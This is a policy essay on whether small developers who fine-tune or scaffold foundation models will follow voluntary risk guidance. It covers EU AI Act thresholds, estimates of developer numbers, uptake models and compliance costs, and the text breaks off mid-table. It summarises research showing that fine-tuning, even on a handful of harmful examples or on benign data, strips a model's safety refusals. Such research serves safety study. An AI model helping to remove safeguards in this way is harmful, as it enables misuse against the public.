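# Can small downstream AI developers be brought to follow voluntary risk guidance?

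## Downstream AI developers and the doubt about voluntary guidance

A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks. Few organisations can afford to build one, but many more adapt one that somebody else built. They do this by fine-tuning (further training, usually on a much smaller dataset) or by scaffolding (adding software around the model that gives it tools, memory or a sequence of steps without changing its weights, the numbers it learned in training). Those who adapt a model are downstream developers, and the organisation that built it is the upstream developer. Some downstream developers are multinationals, but others are start-ups, academics or individuals, and many of them have few staff, little money and no specialist in risk or compliance.

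Governments worried about what downstream developers do to models can publish voluntary guidance, which is advice on managing risk that developers are not legally required to follow. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) recommended this in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, but doubted that the guidance would be widely adopted, because downstream developers are numerous, their number is growing fast, and they often have little to spend.

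### From upstream developer to user

Llama, a family of models from Meta, is an example of how the chain works. Meta is the upstream developer because it trains the models, and it releases their weights. Hugging Face, a model hub where people share and download models, hosts them. The team behind Meditron, a family of medical language models, is the downstream developer because it fine-tunes Llama for medicine. The user, perhaps a patient with a question about a drug, is at the end of the chain. Williams and colleagues list all of these in their overview of the chain, along with the companies that supply computing power and data and the app stores that distribute finished products.

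In other chains, the downstream developer works through an API, an interface for using a model that stays on someone else's servers. A firm that fine-tunes one of OpenAI's GPT models this way uploads training examples and gets access to a customised model, but never holds the weights. It can change and inspect less of the model than the Meditron team can. OpenAI can monitor what its API customers do, whereas Meta can see little of how a model is used once someone has downloaded it.

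### How a modification raises risk

Modifying a model can make it better at something dangerous. For example, a security firm that makes a model better at finding holes in its clients' software also makes it better at finding holes in anyone else's. Williams and colleagues draw on 2023 work by Davidson and others, who estimated how much extra training compute (computing power spent on training) would match the gain from a given technique. Most of the techniques improved benchmark scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and many by more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training. Those figures describe models that are now old, but the mechanism does not depend on the exact numbers.

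A modification can also weaken the upstream developer's safeguards, because further training can undo the training that made the model refuse certain requests. In *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning*, Henderson, Qi and colleagues (2024) deliberately fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with a broad range of harmful requests, which took ten harmful examples and cost less than $0.20. More awkwardly for anyone writing guidance, they also found that fine-tuning on popular, harmless datasets weakened the safeguards, though by less. They imagined a developer who customises a model for a school app without realising that the refusals have gone.

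Something similar still happens with more recent models. In *SafeTune* (2026), a paper on repairing such damage, researchers fine-tuned a small Llama model on 8,000 patient-doctor consultations. Its score on a medical exam benchmark fell only slightly, from 52.5 to 50.6 per cent, but its refusal rate on a standard set of harmful requests fell from 87.0 to 57.5 per cent. A developer who checked only the medical score would have seen nothing wrong. One of the paper's repair methods reversed much of the drop in refusals in under five seconds, but a developer would need to know about the problem to use it.

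Other medical fine-tunes have also scored worse on safety than their base models. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, compared two medical fine-tunes with their Qwen3 base models. The safety score fell from 5.60 to 4.50 for the smaller model and from 6.40 to 4.85 for the larger. In *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026), a medical fine-tune of Qwen3-8B did worse than its base on every safety-relevant measure. In a small sample of 40 pairs of cases that differed only in the patient's demographic details, it gave biased judgments in 13 pairs, compared with 6 for the base.

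The effect is not universal, though. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) compared 14 medical fine-tunes with their base models by asking each to direct a simulated hospital robot to do harmful things. Fine-tuning did not make the group, which included the Llama 3.1-based Meditron3, significantly safer overall, but the results do not show that medical fine-tuning reliably makes models less safe either. One possible reason is that the base models had little safety to lose, since the median open-weight model in the wider test already broke medical ethics in 72.8 per cent of its responses.

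All of this is laboratory evidence. Williams and colleagues concede that verifiable cases of real harm from a downstream modification are "surprisingly scarce". They suggest this may be because harm is hard to trace to a modification and journalists rarely ask whether the model behind an incident had been modified. These explanations are plausible, but they don't show that the harm is large.

### Why binding model rules miss most small developers

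The European Union's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, roughly the Act's term for a foundation model. Providers must keep technical documentation, inform those who build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act did not specify when someone who modifies such a model also becomes a provider.

Under guidelines published in July 2025, a modifier becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (European Commission, 2025). The Commission's indicative criterion is that the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ floating-point operations (the arithmetic steps in which training compute is counted)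 for an original model with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ for one without.

This is a very high bar. The Commission notes that training compute is typically proportional to the number of parameters in the model multiplied by the number of training examples. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't change the number of parameters, so the compute ratio depends on how much data each developer used. If the upstream developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of words, a downstream developer would have to train on about 5 trillion to cross the threshold. The 8,000 consultations in *SafeTune*, at a generous thousand tokens each, come to 8 million, and several passes over the data would multiply that only by a small factor. Yet that fine-tune took almost thirty points off the model's refusal rate. Compute is therefore a poor proxy for lost safeguards, though it may be a fair one for gains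 in capability.

The Commission expected few modifications to meet the criterion and described it as primarily forward-looking. Developers who do meet it mostly need to document only the modification and the data they added. If they modified a systemic-risk model, they also take on the heavier duties for such models. Scaffolding cannot meet the criterion because it involves no training. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared existing compute thresholds and found none that attaches duties to inference, meaning running a model after training.

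It is less clear who is responsible for a modified model that stays below the threshold. The law firm Orrick, in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), read the guidelines as implying that the original provider remains responsible, except possibly where the modifier markets the model under its own name. But the Act does not require modifiers to tell the provider what they changed, so the provider may be responsible for changes it does not know about.

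The one-third criterion appears to have remained unchanged through 2026. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) applied it in April to developers who build agents on other companies' models. The EU's AI Office, however, gained the power to enforce the duties on model providers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In the United States, state laws on frontier AI apply only to the largest developers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets the annual revenue threshold for its main duties at $500 million, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

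Small developers who fall outside the model rules can still fall under the AI Act's separate rules for finished AI systems, which apply regardless of compute. The Act's transparency duties began to apply in August 2026 and, as *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) points out, also cover the demo applications that people host on Hugging Face. Anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider, a rule that *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes from the one for models. The high-risk rules are not yet in force. After this year's amendment, they will apply from December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists and from August 2028 to AI inside regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026.

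Older laws also apply. Williams and colleagues mention the General Data Protection Regulation, which covers personal data in a fine-tuning dataset, and the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security standards for products with digital elements. Consumer law and sector rules, such as those on medical devices, still apply too. The main thing missing for small developers is a binding rule about the modification itself, one that would require them to check whether the model still refuses requests it refused before. Voluntary guidance would have to cover that check.

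### Three policy options

Williams and colleagues consider three approaches, which governments can combine.

Governments could regulate downstream developers directly, for example by requiring them to register, test the modified model, report incidents, or update the model card, a document published with a model that describes its uses, limits and tests. A regulator could then step in when a modification is dangerous. But the number and variety of firms covered would make this difficult. Compliance costs burden small firms most, and some would leave the market. Others would not comply if they thought enforcement unlikely. Even a willing developer may lack the access or information to find out how its modification changed the model.

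Governments could instead regulate upstream developers and hold them responsible for what others might do to their models. An upstream developer can monitor fine-tuning through its API, vet customers, forbid certain modifications or build a safety margin into its own risk assessment. This would keep the number of regulated firms small. But many of these measures are impractical once the weights are public, and no upstream developer can foresee every modification. A developer held responsible for its customers may also forbid modifications altogether.

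The remaining option is to pass no new regulation on modifications and rely on tort law and voluntary guidance. Tort law makes people liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. It can deal with risks nobody predicted, but it acts only after the harm, develops slowly and leaves the injured party to prove what went wrong inside a model they cannot examine. Guidance needs no new legislation and lets a government try out a requirement before making it binding. However, Williams and colleagues warn that "encouraging widespread adoption of voluntary guidance could be particularly challenging".

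They still recommend voluntary guidance, "at the very least". This is consistent, because several of the benefits they describe do not depend on wide adoption. Guidance can establish good practice (their draft includes assessing a modification that a developer suspects of raising risk) and later serve as the basis for regulation. It gives downstream developers grounds to press upstream ones for information. A court might consult it when deciding whether a developer took reasonable care. They also expect that regulation of upstream developers will be necessary, and they want governments to monitor harms from modified models and be ready to impose narrow duties on downstream developers if needed.

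### The doubt as an argument

Williams and colleagues express the doubt in a single sentence of the article. The argument below is one possible reconstruction of it. They assert the first three premises, and the other three seem necessary for the reasoning to work.

1. Downstream developers are very many.
2. They multiply quickly.
3. Many of them have few resources.
4. Developers with few resources adopt voluntary guidance less than others do.
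5. No affordable incentive or support changes this enough.
6. Risk falls only if adoption is wide.

Therefore voluntary guidance will not be enough.

"Enough" here means enough to reduce the risk from downstream modifications to an acceptable level without binding rules. Williams and colleagues are more cautious than the reconstruction, writing that guidance and tort law "may not fully address" the risks.

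The more developers there are, the more effort it takes to reach them all, though large numbers do not by themselves imply low uptake (the share of developers who adopt the guidance). Growth makes reaching them harder. If 60 per cent of developers follow a piece of guidance and their number then doubles, but none of the newcomers has heard of it, uptake drops to 30 per cent even though nobody has stopped following it.

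The link between scarce resources and low adoption is an empirical claim, and the reason for the link matters as much as whether it exists. A developer may skip a safety test because it cannot pay for one, because no customer asks for one, or because, like the imagined maker of the school app, it does not know that anything has changed. Cheaper tools would help with the cost, and pressure from buyers or courts would provide a motive, but both would do little for a developer who never learns that the problem exists. The premise that no affordable incentive or support is enough is the hardest of the six to establish, because it must be true of all such remedies, whether used alone or together.

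The last premise assumes that risk is spread evenly across developers, which may not be true. If a few modified models account for most of the use, then adoption by the few teams behind them could prevent most accidental harm, and the many other developers would matter much less. But adoption would do little to stop deliberate misuse. Williams and colleagues count malicious actors among downstream developers, and these actors will not follow voluntary guidance. Even if nearly everyone else did, one of them could strip the safeguards from an open model and share the result.

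## How many downstream developers there are and how fast they multiply

Williams and colleagues thought that downstream developers numbered "in the thousands". They noted that Hugging Face hosted over 900,000 models, many of which seemed to be modified versions of others, and that Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service grew from over 1,000 customer organisations in early 2023 to over 18,000 late that year. Both figures are much higher now, but neither is a count of developers. My rough estimate, which depends on assumptions about the proxies below, is that about 100,000 developers publish fine-tuned models. The total is a few million if people who build software around a model count too.

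### Who counts as a downstream developer

Williams and colleagues deliberately define "downstream developer" broadly, but they exclude anyone who uses a model without modifying it. That boundary is hard to apply in practice.

Quantisation, the usual way to compress a model, stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. This changes the weights, so on a literal reading people who only compress models are downstream developers, even though they have trained nothing and usually want the model to behave as it did before. Including them makes the total much larger. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) draws family trees from the metadata of 1.86 million Hugging Face models. One IBM model, Granite 3.1, had 18 direct derivatives, of which 13 were quantised copies and 5 were fine-tunes, but the other 128 models in its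 tree all descended from two of the fine-tunes.

A firm that writes a long system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, is harder to classify. Williams and colleagues list prompting as an example of modification, along with scaffolding and tool use, so a firm that gives a customer-service chatbot several pages of instructions would seem to count as a downstream developer. But the prompt does not change the model's weights, and one could equally say that the firm uses the model as it is. If every prompt counts, then anyone who asks a chatbot to reason step by step is a downstream developer, and the term no longer separates developers from users. A reasonable compromise would be to count prompt writers only if their prompts shape what other people receive, which would include the firm but not its customers.

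A hobbyist who builds an agent almost certainly counts as a downstream developer, because an agent is a model with scaffolding that lets it carry out tasks on its own. Hobbyists are hard to find, though, because they may call a model through an API, keep the code on a laptop and never upload anything. Some publish their code on GitHub, a platform for sharing software. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites the 2026 Stanford AI Index, which counted over 5 million AI-related projects there in late 2025, up from a million in 2020. But "AI-related" is a loose label, and many of those projects may not modify a foundation model.

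According to Hugging Face, coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex now also build datasets, train models and launch applications on the hub, and have made tens of millions of requests. If an agent fine-tunes a model and uploads it overnight, the developer is surely the person who set it to work, since that person can read guidance and answer for the result. The agent adds a repository (a model's page and files on the hub) without adding a developer. The public data don't show how many repositories agents have added, because Hugging Face publishes only each tool's share of the traffic. Those shares do show that the amount of activity is a poor guide to the number of users. In June 2026, Antigravity and Cursor's command-line tool each had a little over 6 per cent of agent users, but Cursor's tool made almost four times as many requests.

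It also matters whether a count is of firms or of people. Microsoft (2026) told investors in July that Levi Strauss is bringing more than 1,000 specialised agents onto Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI applications. Microsoft counts Levi Strauss as one customer, but a count of individuals might include dozens of people there, and a count of agents would include over a thousand. The firm is probably the right unit for voluntary guidance, because one management decision can cover everyone who works there.

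### What the public counts measure

The best-documented proxy for the number of downstream developers is the number of public model repositories on Hugging Face. Williams and colleagues cited a figure of 900,000 in March 2025, but it was probably already out of date, since Hugging Face (2026) reported that the number had nearly doubled to more than 2 million in 2025. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Visibility and Technical Reuse*, counted 2,556,240 on 3 February 2026. The total had passed 3 million by the end of November, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's report on Hugging Face's autumn figures, *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026).

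The number of repositories differs from the number of developers, however. Wang and colleagues found 1.22 million account profiles, or about two models per account. The figure rises to between three and four repositories per account if datasets and Spaces (small web applications that run on the hub) are included. Some accounts belong to whole organisations, and some people may have more than one account.

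Not every model is a modification of another. The same team found 741,419 declared links between a model and its source, so at most 29 per cent of the models had a declared parent. The rest include models trained from scratch and modifications whose uploaders did not say what they started from.

Many uploaded models are hardly used. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) excluded every model with fewer than 200 downloads, leaving 851,000 of the 1.88 million then on the hub. In 2026 the analyst firm theCUBE Research put the share with fewer than 200 lifetime downloads at 85.6 per cent, which would leave only about 430,000 of 2.96 million. A model's lifetime downloads cannot fall, and half of the more popular models are unlikely to have disappeared within a year, so the two sources probably count downloads differently.

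Spam also complicates the count. In *The ATOM Report* (2026), Lambert and Brand counted derivatives of leading open language models, excluding copies that people had repackaged to run on their own machines and anything with five or fewer downloads. Their data still had an odd spike in June 2024, which they attributed mostly to spam.

The hub also misses many people who do modify models, including customers who fine-tune through an API, firms that keep modified weights to themselves, and most of those who build scaffolding. Some scaffolding appears as Spaces, of which there were about 1.5 million by November. Wang and colleagues found that, after 2022, over 90 per cent of the recorded links between Spaces and models involved another account's model. This suggests that people who build Spaces mostly work with other people's models, although most Spaces have no recorded link to a model.

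Microsoft's figures count organisations, which avoids the problem of multiple uploads, but they cover two different products. The 18,000 customers of 2023 used the Azure OpenAI service. The 80,000 that Microsoft (2025) announced in October 2025 were customers of Azure AI Foundry, a broader product with tools for building agents and over 11,000 models from many companies. Foundry had 100,000 customers by July 2026. Only the two Foundry figures are comparable. Between them, the number of customers grew 25 per cent in nine months, or about 35 per cent a year.

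A Foundry customer may not be a downstream developer, since a firm can call a model there without changing it. The number of customers is also a poor measure of how much they build. Foundry's revenue more than doubled in the year to July 2026, so existing customers were probably spending much more.

OpenAI counts individual developers. It had 2 million weekly developers in 2023, according to a Coconote transcript of its October 2025 keynote. At the same event, OpenAI (2025) announced that 4 million developers "have built with OpenAI". The earlier figure is for people active in a given week, while the later one appears to cover everyone who has ever built something, so the two don't show that the number of developers doubled. Because a running total can't fall, it could have reached 4 million even if fewer people were building each week than in 2023.

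Over the same period, traffic on OpenAI's API rose twentyfold, from about 300 million tokens a minute to 6 billion, but a few large customers could account for much of the increase.

### A rough range for the population

The narrowest group worth estimating is people and firms who publish a fine-tuned version of somebody else's model. If 5 in 18 of Wang and colleagues' 741,419 declared links are fine-tunes, as among the direct derivatives of Granite 3.1, there are about 206,000 fine-tuned models. At 2.1 models per account, about 98,000 accounts would have published them.

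The figure of 100,000 is a guess at the order of magnitude, not a minimum, because every step in the calculation is uncertain. It relies on one IBM model, which may not be typical, and if all the links were fine-tunes, the result would be about 350,000 accounts. A few prolific uploaders could make the true number much lower. But the calculation leaves out everyone who did not name a parent model or did not publish, and it uses data from February.

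Adding people who build scaffolding makes the population much larger. OpenAI's 4 million is the biggest available count of people who build on a model. If half of them have since stopped, and people who build only on other models add between zero and 2 million, the total is 2 to 4 million. Both assumptions are guesses, and the 4 million may include many people who tried the API once and changed nothing.

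If writing a prompt for others to use makes someone a downstream developer, no public count comes close to including them all. The group would include a large share of the businesses that run a chatbot, as well as people with no technical training who share a customised assistant with friends.

There are very many downstream developers on any of these readings, and "thousands" looks too low even for the narrowest. It is less clear how many of them are small, because none of the counts sorts developers by staff or budget. Hugging Face's spring report suggests that individuals and small groups are at least not a fringe, since independent or unaffiliated developers accounted for 39 per cent of downloads in 2025, up from 17 per cent before 2022.

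### How fast the number is growing

Hugging Face's users and models both nearly doubled in 2025, but the number of models has grown more slowly since. According to theCUBE Research, the total rose from 2.43 million in January 2026 to 2.96 million in August, a rate of about 40 per cent a year, which is close to the 35 per cent for Foundry's customers. AI-related projects on GitHub also grew by an average of about 38 per cent a year between 2020 and 2025. These proxies measure such different things that the similarity in their growth rates may be a coincidence, but the more recent ones suggest fast growth that is well short of doubling every year.

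Growth may not be exponential. Constellation Research quoted Hugging Face's summer report, which put the number of derivatives of Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models, at 151,448. That number had risen by roughly 180 to 210 a day throughout the first seven months of 2026. At a steady 200 a day, the percentage growth rate would fall as the total rose, from 48 per cent in the first year to 33 per cent in the next.

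The number of downstream developers is growing partly because modifying a model has become cheap and convenient. Many developers now use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains only a small number of weights. Longpre and colleagues found that the use of this technique had grown 1.4-fold and the use of quantisation fivefold. They also describe new intermediaries who compress, fine-tune or repackage the main models for others. Unsloth, a community account on Hugging Face, publishes versions that are ready for fine-tuning, so a newcomer can skip much of the preparation.

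Small open models also make it easier to become a downstream developer. Lambert and Brand followed about 1,500 leading open language models and found that those with fewer than 10 billion parameters received about 75 per cent of the downloads. Across the whole hub, the median downloaded model in 2025 had only 406 million parameters, small enough for an ordinary laptop. Automated systems inflate the download counts of small models, so these figures overstate how many people choose them. They still show that a developer can find plenty of models to modify without renting a data centre.

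The larger open models have also become more attractive. 凤凰网 reported that, on some benchmarks, the leading ones scored about as well as the best closed models had two to five months earlier, and that they cost about a tenth as much in some uses. A firm that would once have paid for a closed model now has more reason to adapt an open one.

Coding agents can write a training script, run it and fix the errors, so people who could not have done this themselves can now become developers. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, says that one in three pull requests (proposed code changes) on the site now involves an agent. But agents also let existing developers produce more. If someone who used to publish two models a year now publishes twenty, the number of repositories grows without any new developers. Repository counts may therefore increasingly overstate the growth in developers.

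### How quickly projects are abandoned

Many downstream projects appear to be short-lived. According to Hugging Face's spring report, engagement with an open model tends to peak almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average. *What do we know about Hugging Face?* (2024) compared Hugging Face with NPM and PyPI, two registries of ordinary software packages, and found significantly higher turnover on Hugging Face.

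People also seem to remove a lot of what they upload. 凤凰网 reported about 2 million new repositories of all kinds in the first ten months of 2026, but the combined total of models, datasets and Spaces rose by only about 1.4 million between January and the end of November. Deletions could explain the gap, though some of the new repositories may be private or belong to other categories.

None of this measures how often developers quit. A developer can lose interest in one model because they have moved on to the next, or stay in business after a model falls out of use, so projects can turn over quickly while the group of people behind them stays fairly stable.

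When developers leave, their models often remain. Wang and colleagues found that newer Spaces increasingly use models that are at least a year old. Some of those models may no longer be maintained, in which case new guidance will not lead anyone to test or repair them. More active developers could adopt the guidance while many people kept using models from developers who had left before it existed.

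### What growth does to uptake

How growth affects uptake depends on how developers come to adopt the guidance. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 100,000 developers, none of whom follow the guidance, and that their number doubles every year because newcomers arrive and nobody leaves.

A government programme now persuades 5,000 developers a year to adopt the guidance. After one year, uptake is 2.5 per cent, or 5,000 of 200,000 developers. After five years, the programme has persuaded 25,000, but there are 3.2 million developers, so uptake is below 1 per cent. The programme is as effective as it was in the first year, but it is too small for the number of developers.

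Suppose instead that there is no programme, but 30 per cent of newcomers adopt the practice when they start, perhaps because it comes with their tools. After one year, 30,000 of the 200,000 developers have adopted it, or 15 per cent. The original 100,000 never adopt it, but their share of the total shrinks, so uptake approaches 30 per cent.

The table gives both cases for a population that doubles each year and for one that grows by 40 per cent a year, which is closer to the recent proxies.

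| Years | Programme, doubling | Adoption on entry, doubling | Programme, 40% growth | Adoption on entry, 40% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 15.0% | 3.6% | 8.6% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 22.5% | 5.1% | 14.7% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.3% | 5.5% | 19.1% |
| 4 | 1.3% | 28.1% | 5.2% | 22.2% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 29.1% | 4.6% | 24.4% |

Slower growth in the number of developers helps the programme but delays the effect of adoption on entry. But even at 40 per cent growth, uptake from the programme peaks in the third year and then declines.

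Developers also leave, and a general formula can allow for that. Let *g* be the net growth rate and *x* the share of developers who quit each year, with adopters and others equally likely to quit. The share of this year's developers who were already there last year is then

*r* = (1 − *x*) / (1 + *g*).

The remaining share, 1 − *r*, are newcomers. If a fraction *p* of newcomers adopt on entry, and a programme persuades *c* further developers in a year when the population is *N*, uptake *u* follows

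*u*(this year) = *r* × *u*(last year) + (1 − *r*) × *p* + *c*/*N*.

Without the programme, the gap between uptake and *p* shrinks by the factor *r* every year, so uptake ends up at *p* wherever it started. This means uptake can fall as well as rise. If 60 per cent of today's developers follow the guidance but only 10 per cent of newcomers do, uptake will drift down towards 10 per cent.

Exits speed this up. If the population grows by 40 per cent a year while 30 per cent of developers quit, *r* is 0.7/1.4, or 0.5. That is the same as in a population that doubles each year without exits, so adoption on entry again produces 15 per cent after one year and 29 per cent after five. The programme's uptake after five years is 2.6 per cent, compared with 4.6 per cent without exits, because some of the developers it persuaded leave.

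When some developers quit each year, a programme that persuades a fixed number annually can reach only a limited share of them, even if the population does not grow. If 30 per cent of 100,000 developers quit each year and others replace them, a programme that persuades 5,000 a year levels off at about 17 per cent adoption, when it loses as many adopters as it gains.

The programme's prospects also depend on whether the number of developers grows exponentially. If 50,000 newcomers arrived every year and nobody left, persuading 5,000 a year would eventually bring uptake close to 10 per cent. If the number of developers doubled every year, the programme would have to persuade twice as many each year just to approach 5 per cent. So if developers in general are arriving at a steady rate, as Qwen derivatives are, growth is less of an obstacle than the doubling example suggests.

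Two of the formula's simplifications could matter in practice. Developers who adopt the guidance may be better organised and stay in business longer than others, which would push uptake above *p*. Adopters may also later stop following it. If a fifth of them stopped each year in the doubling example, uptake from adoption on entry would settle at 25 per cent instead of 30.

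## What voluntary guidance asks of a small developer

Whether a developer has the resources to follow guidance depends on what the guidance involves. Almost anyone can follow a page of advice, but a management system that has to pass an outside audit can cost a small firm a noticeable share of its income.

A hypothetical firm can serve as a test case. It has two software developers and a founder who handles sales and everything else. None of them has worked in medicine, risk or compliance. They fine-tune an open model to answer patients' questions, run it on rented servers and sell the service to clinics for $300,000 a year.

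### Who can enforce what

Several kinds of document go by the name of guidance, and they differ in who can make a developer comply.

Guidance in the strict sense is only advice. A developer can follow half of it or none, and nobody can enforce the rest.

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) marks requirements with "shall" and recommendations with "should". The code is voluntary, but an organisation that chooses to comply must meet every requirement, according to the law firm Burges Salmon's *The Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*. No regulator checks compliance, but a firm that falsely advertised it might face a claim under consumer law for misleading its customers.

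A technical standard is a specification that a standards body has agreed through a formal procedure, worded precisely enough for an outsider to check whether it has been followed. The standards body doesn't enforce it, and it becomes binding only when a law or a contract refers to it.

In certification, an outside body audits the firm, issues a certificate and can later suspend or withdraw it. iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* summarises the rules for these steps. The certification body cannot fine the firm or stop it from selling its product.

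A party to a contract can go to court if the other party breaks it. If a hospital makes a certificate a condition of purchase, it can end the contract or claim damages when the firm loses the certificate. Investors and large customers increasingly look into how young companies govern their AI, according to KPMG's *ISO/IEC 42001 for growth companies*, though KPMG sells advice on the subject. Guidance can also be designed to spread through contracts. Under the European standard that developed from the UK code, an organisation should ensure that its external providers follow the standard too. A hospital that adopted the standard would therefore have a reason to impose it on the three-person firm, which would have little choice but to comply.

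### What the main instruments contain

The AI Risk Management Framework (*AI RMF 1.0*, 2023) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is guidance for organisations of any size, in any sector, that design, develop, deploy or use AI. Its four functions are to govern (build a culture of managing risk), map (establish the context and identify the risks), measure and manage. These divide into 19 categories and 72 subcategories, according to the online summary *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile*. In July 2024, NIST added a profile that suggests actions on 12 risks of generative AI.

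Several of the 12 risks clearly apply to the three-person firm, including confident false statements, loss of privacy and dependence on components from other companies. But someone in the firm has to decide which of the 72 subcategories matter for its product, and that takes some of the expertise the firm lacks. The framework is also changing. In July 2025 the White House instructed NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The revision was still in progress in August 2026.

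ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a standard for an AI management system, the policies, roles, records and reviews an organisation uses to control its AI. It applies to organisations that develop, provide or use AI. It lists 38 controls under nine objectives, according to Elevate Consult's *ISO 42001 Certification Cost Breakdown*. An organisation can use the standard privately or seek a certificate. The certificate lasts three years, with a shorter audit every year, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*. Auditors also look at the organisation's own internal audits and management reviews, which in a firm of three may well be done by the person who built the system.

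The UK code sets out 13 security principles, from staff training to the disposal of old models, and applies to individuals as well as organisations. The government widened its definition of a developer to include anyone who adapts a model, partly to reflect the open-source market (*Government response on AI cyber security*, 2025). The code doesn't cover academics who build systems only for research.

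ETSI, a European standards body, turned the code into a technical specification in April 2025 and a European standard that December. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and withdraw any conflicting standards. The current version, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), keeps the code's 13 principles and contains 72 provisions, of which 49 use "shall" and 23 use "should".

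Some of the 49 requirements do not apply to every organisation, but most would apply to the three-person firm. It adapts the model, runs it and controls the training data, so it holds three of the roles that the standard defines: developer, system operator and data custodian. It would have to keep an inventory of its assets, separate the environment in which it trains models, publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities, and write and test plans for incidents and recovery. Other provisions take almost no effort at this size. For example, the standard recommends sending security updates to staff through several channels, such as bulletins and newsletters, but three people in one room can share them in conversation.

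Yet the firm could plausibly meet all 49 requirements without finding out whether fine-tuning had weakened the model's refusals. Developers must re-run evaluations on released models they intend to use and put everything they release through a security assessment. Neither provision mentions comparing the model's refusals before and after a modification. When respondents asked for requirements on ethics, bias and safety, the UK government replied that these topics were outside the code's scope.

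Australia's voluntary guidance is the National Artificial Intelligence Centre's *Guidance for AI adoption* (2025), which replaced a 2024 standard aimed mainly at organisations that deploy AI. The longer of its two versions is for governance professionals and technical experts, and it marks the items that matter most to developers. One is to report remaining risks in a consistent format, such as a model card. The guidance also calls for a register of every AI model and system, with eleven kinds of entry, including fine-tuning, the origin of datasets and test results.

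The shorter version, *Foundations*, is for organisations that are new to AI, including small businesses. It has six practices and 30 actions, 13 of which are labelled as the place to start. These 13 include naming a senior leader as responsible for AI, assessing who might be affected, telling people when they are dealing with AI, testing before deployment and making sure a person can shut the system down.

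The three-person firm could do most of this, though the National Artificial Intelligence Centre also wants organisations to document everything they do under the guidance. One starting action is to ask the supplier of an AI system for proof of testing. A firm that downloads an open model has no salesperson to ask and must rely on the model card. Another starting action is to test that the system performs as intended, which would lead the firm to check its medical answers. Stress-testing the safety controls is among the "next steps", so a firm that stopped after the 13 starting actions could still miss the lost refusals.

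### Five recommendations for downstream developers

The draft guidance from Williams and colleagues deals more directly with modification. The three-person firm holds its model's weights and can run any test it likes. A developer who fine-tunes a closed model through an API has less access and would find some of the guidance's five recommendations much harder to follow.

Three of the recommendations are partly about choosing a model. Developers should modify a model only if its upstream developer provides technical documentation, accepts incident reports and has a responsible use policy that helps them assess risk. An API customer can check for all of these before it starts. It can also follow the policy and report incidents about as well as anyone else, although it may struggle to tell whether an incident came from its own fine-tuning or from the original model.

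Developers should also update the documentation to reflect their changes. An API customer can record its training data, settings and test results, but it cannot examine the changed weights or fill gaps in what the upstream developer disclosed about the original model. If the provider replaces the model behind the API without notice, the customer's records may no longer describe the model it is using.

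The fourth recommendation is to avoid, whenever possible, modifications that are likely to increase risk. A developer can easily avoid training on instructions for making weapons, but Williams and colleagues note that even harmless datasets can weaken safeguards. To follow the recommendation, the developer would need to know which kinds of fine-tuning weaken safeguards in its particular model, and the upstream developer is usually best placed to find out.

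Finally, developers who suspect that a modification has raised risk should assess it, possibly with the upstream developer, and deploy the model only if they can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. An API is enough for a basic assessment. If the provider's terms allow it, the developer can send the same harmful requests to the original and modified models and count the refusals. If the result is bad, the developer can change the training data, add a filter or abandon the modification, but cannot repair the weights directly. A larger weakness is that the assessment depends on the developer suspecting a problem. The imagined maker of the school app suspected nothing, so it would never have started one. A rule to run the comparison after every fine-tune would be easier to follow because developers wouldn't have to suspect a problem first.

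API customers face similar problems with the ETSI standard. They can re-run public evaluations and use whatever the provider discloses to do the required risk assessment of an external component. But the standard also recommends monitoring a system's internal states where this would help with security, and an ordinary API does not expose them. Lewis Silkin's *Setting minimum expectations for AI cyber security* (2025) notes that the UK government's implementation guide does include a scenario for an organisation that uses a public language model through an API.

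### What it would cost the three-person firm

Published estimates of the cost of following AI guidance are scarce. When the UK government consulted on its code, 62 per cent of the 65 organisations that answered a question about costs expected financial or other effects, but very few gave figures.

The estimates below are guesses. They cover Australia's 13 starting actions and the five recommendations from Williams and colleagues, for one product in its first year. They assume the firm starts with no paperwork, adapts free templates and uses a public set of harmful requests for the refusal test.

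| Task | Hours |
|---|---|
| Read the guidance, name a responsible person, adapt a policy template | 8 |
| Check the original model's use policy, documentation and incident channel | 6 |
| Assess effects on patients and screen for unacceptable risks | 16 |
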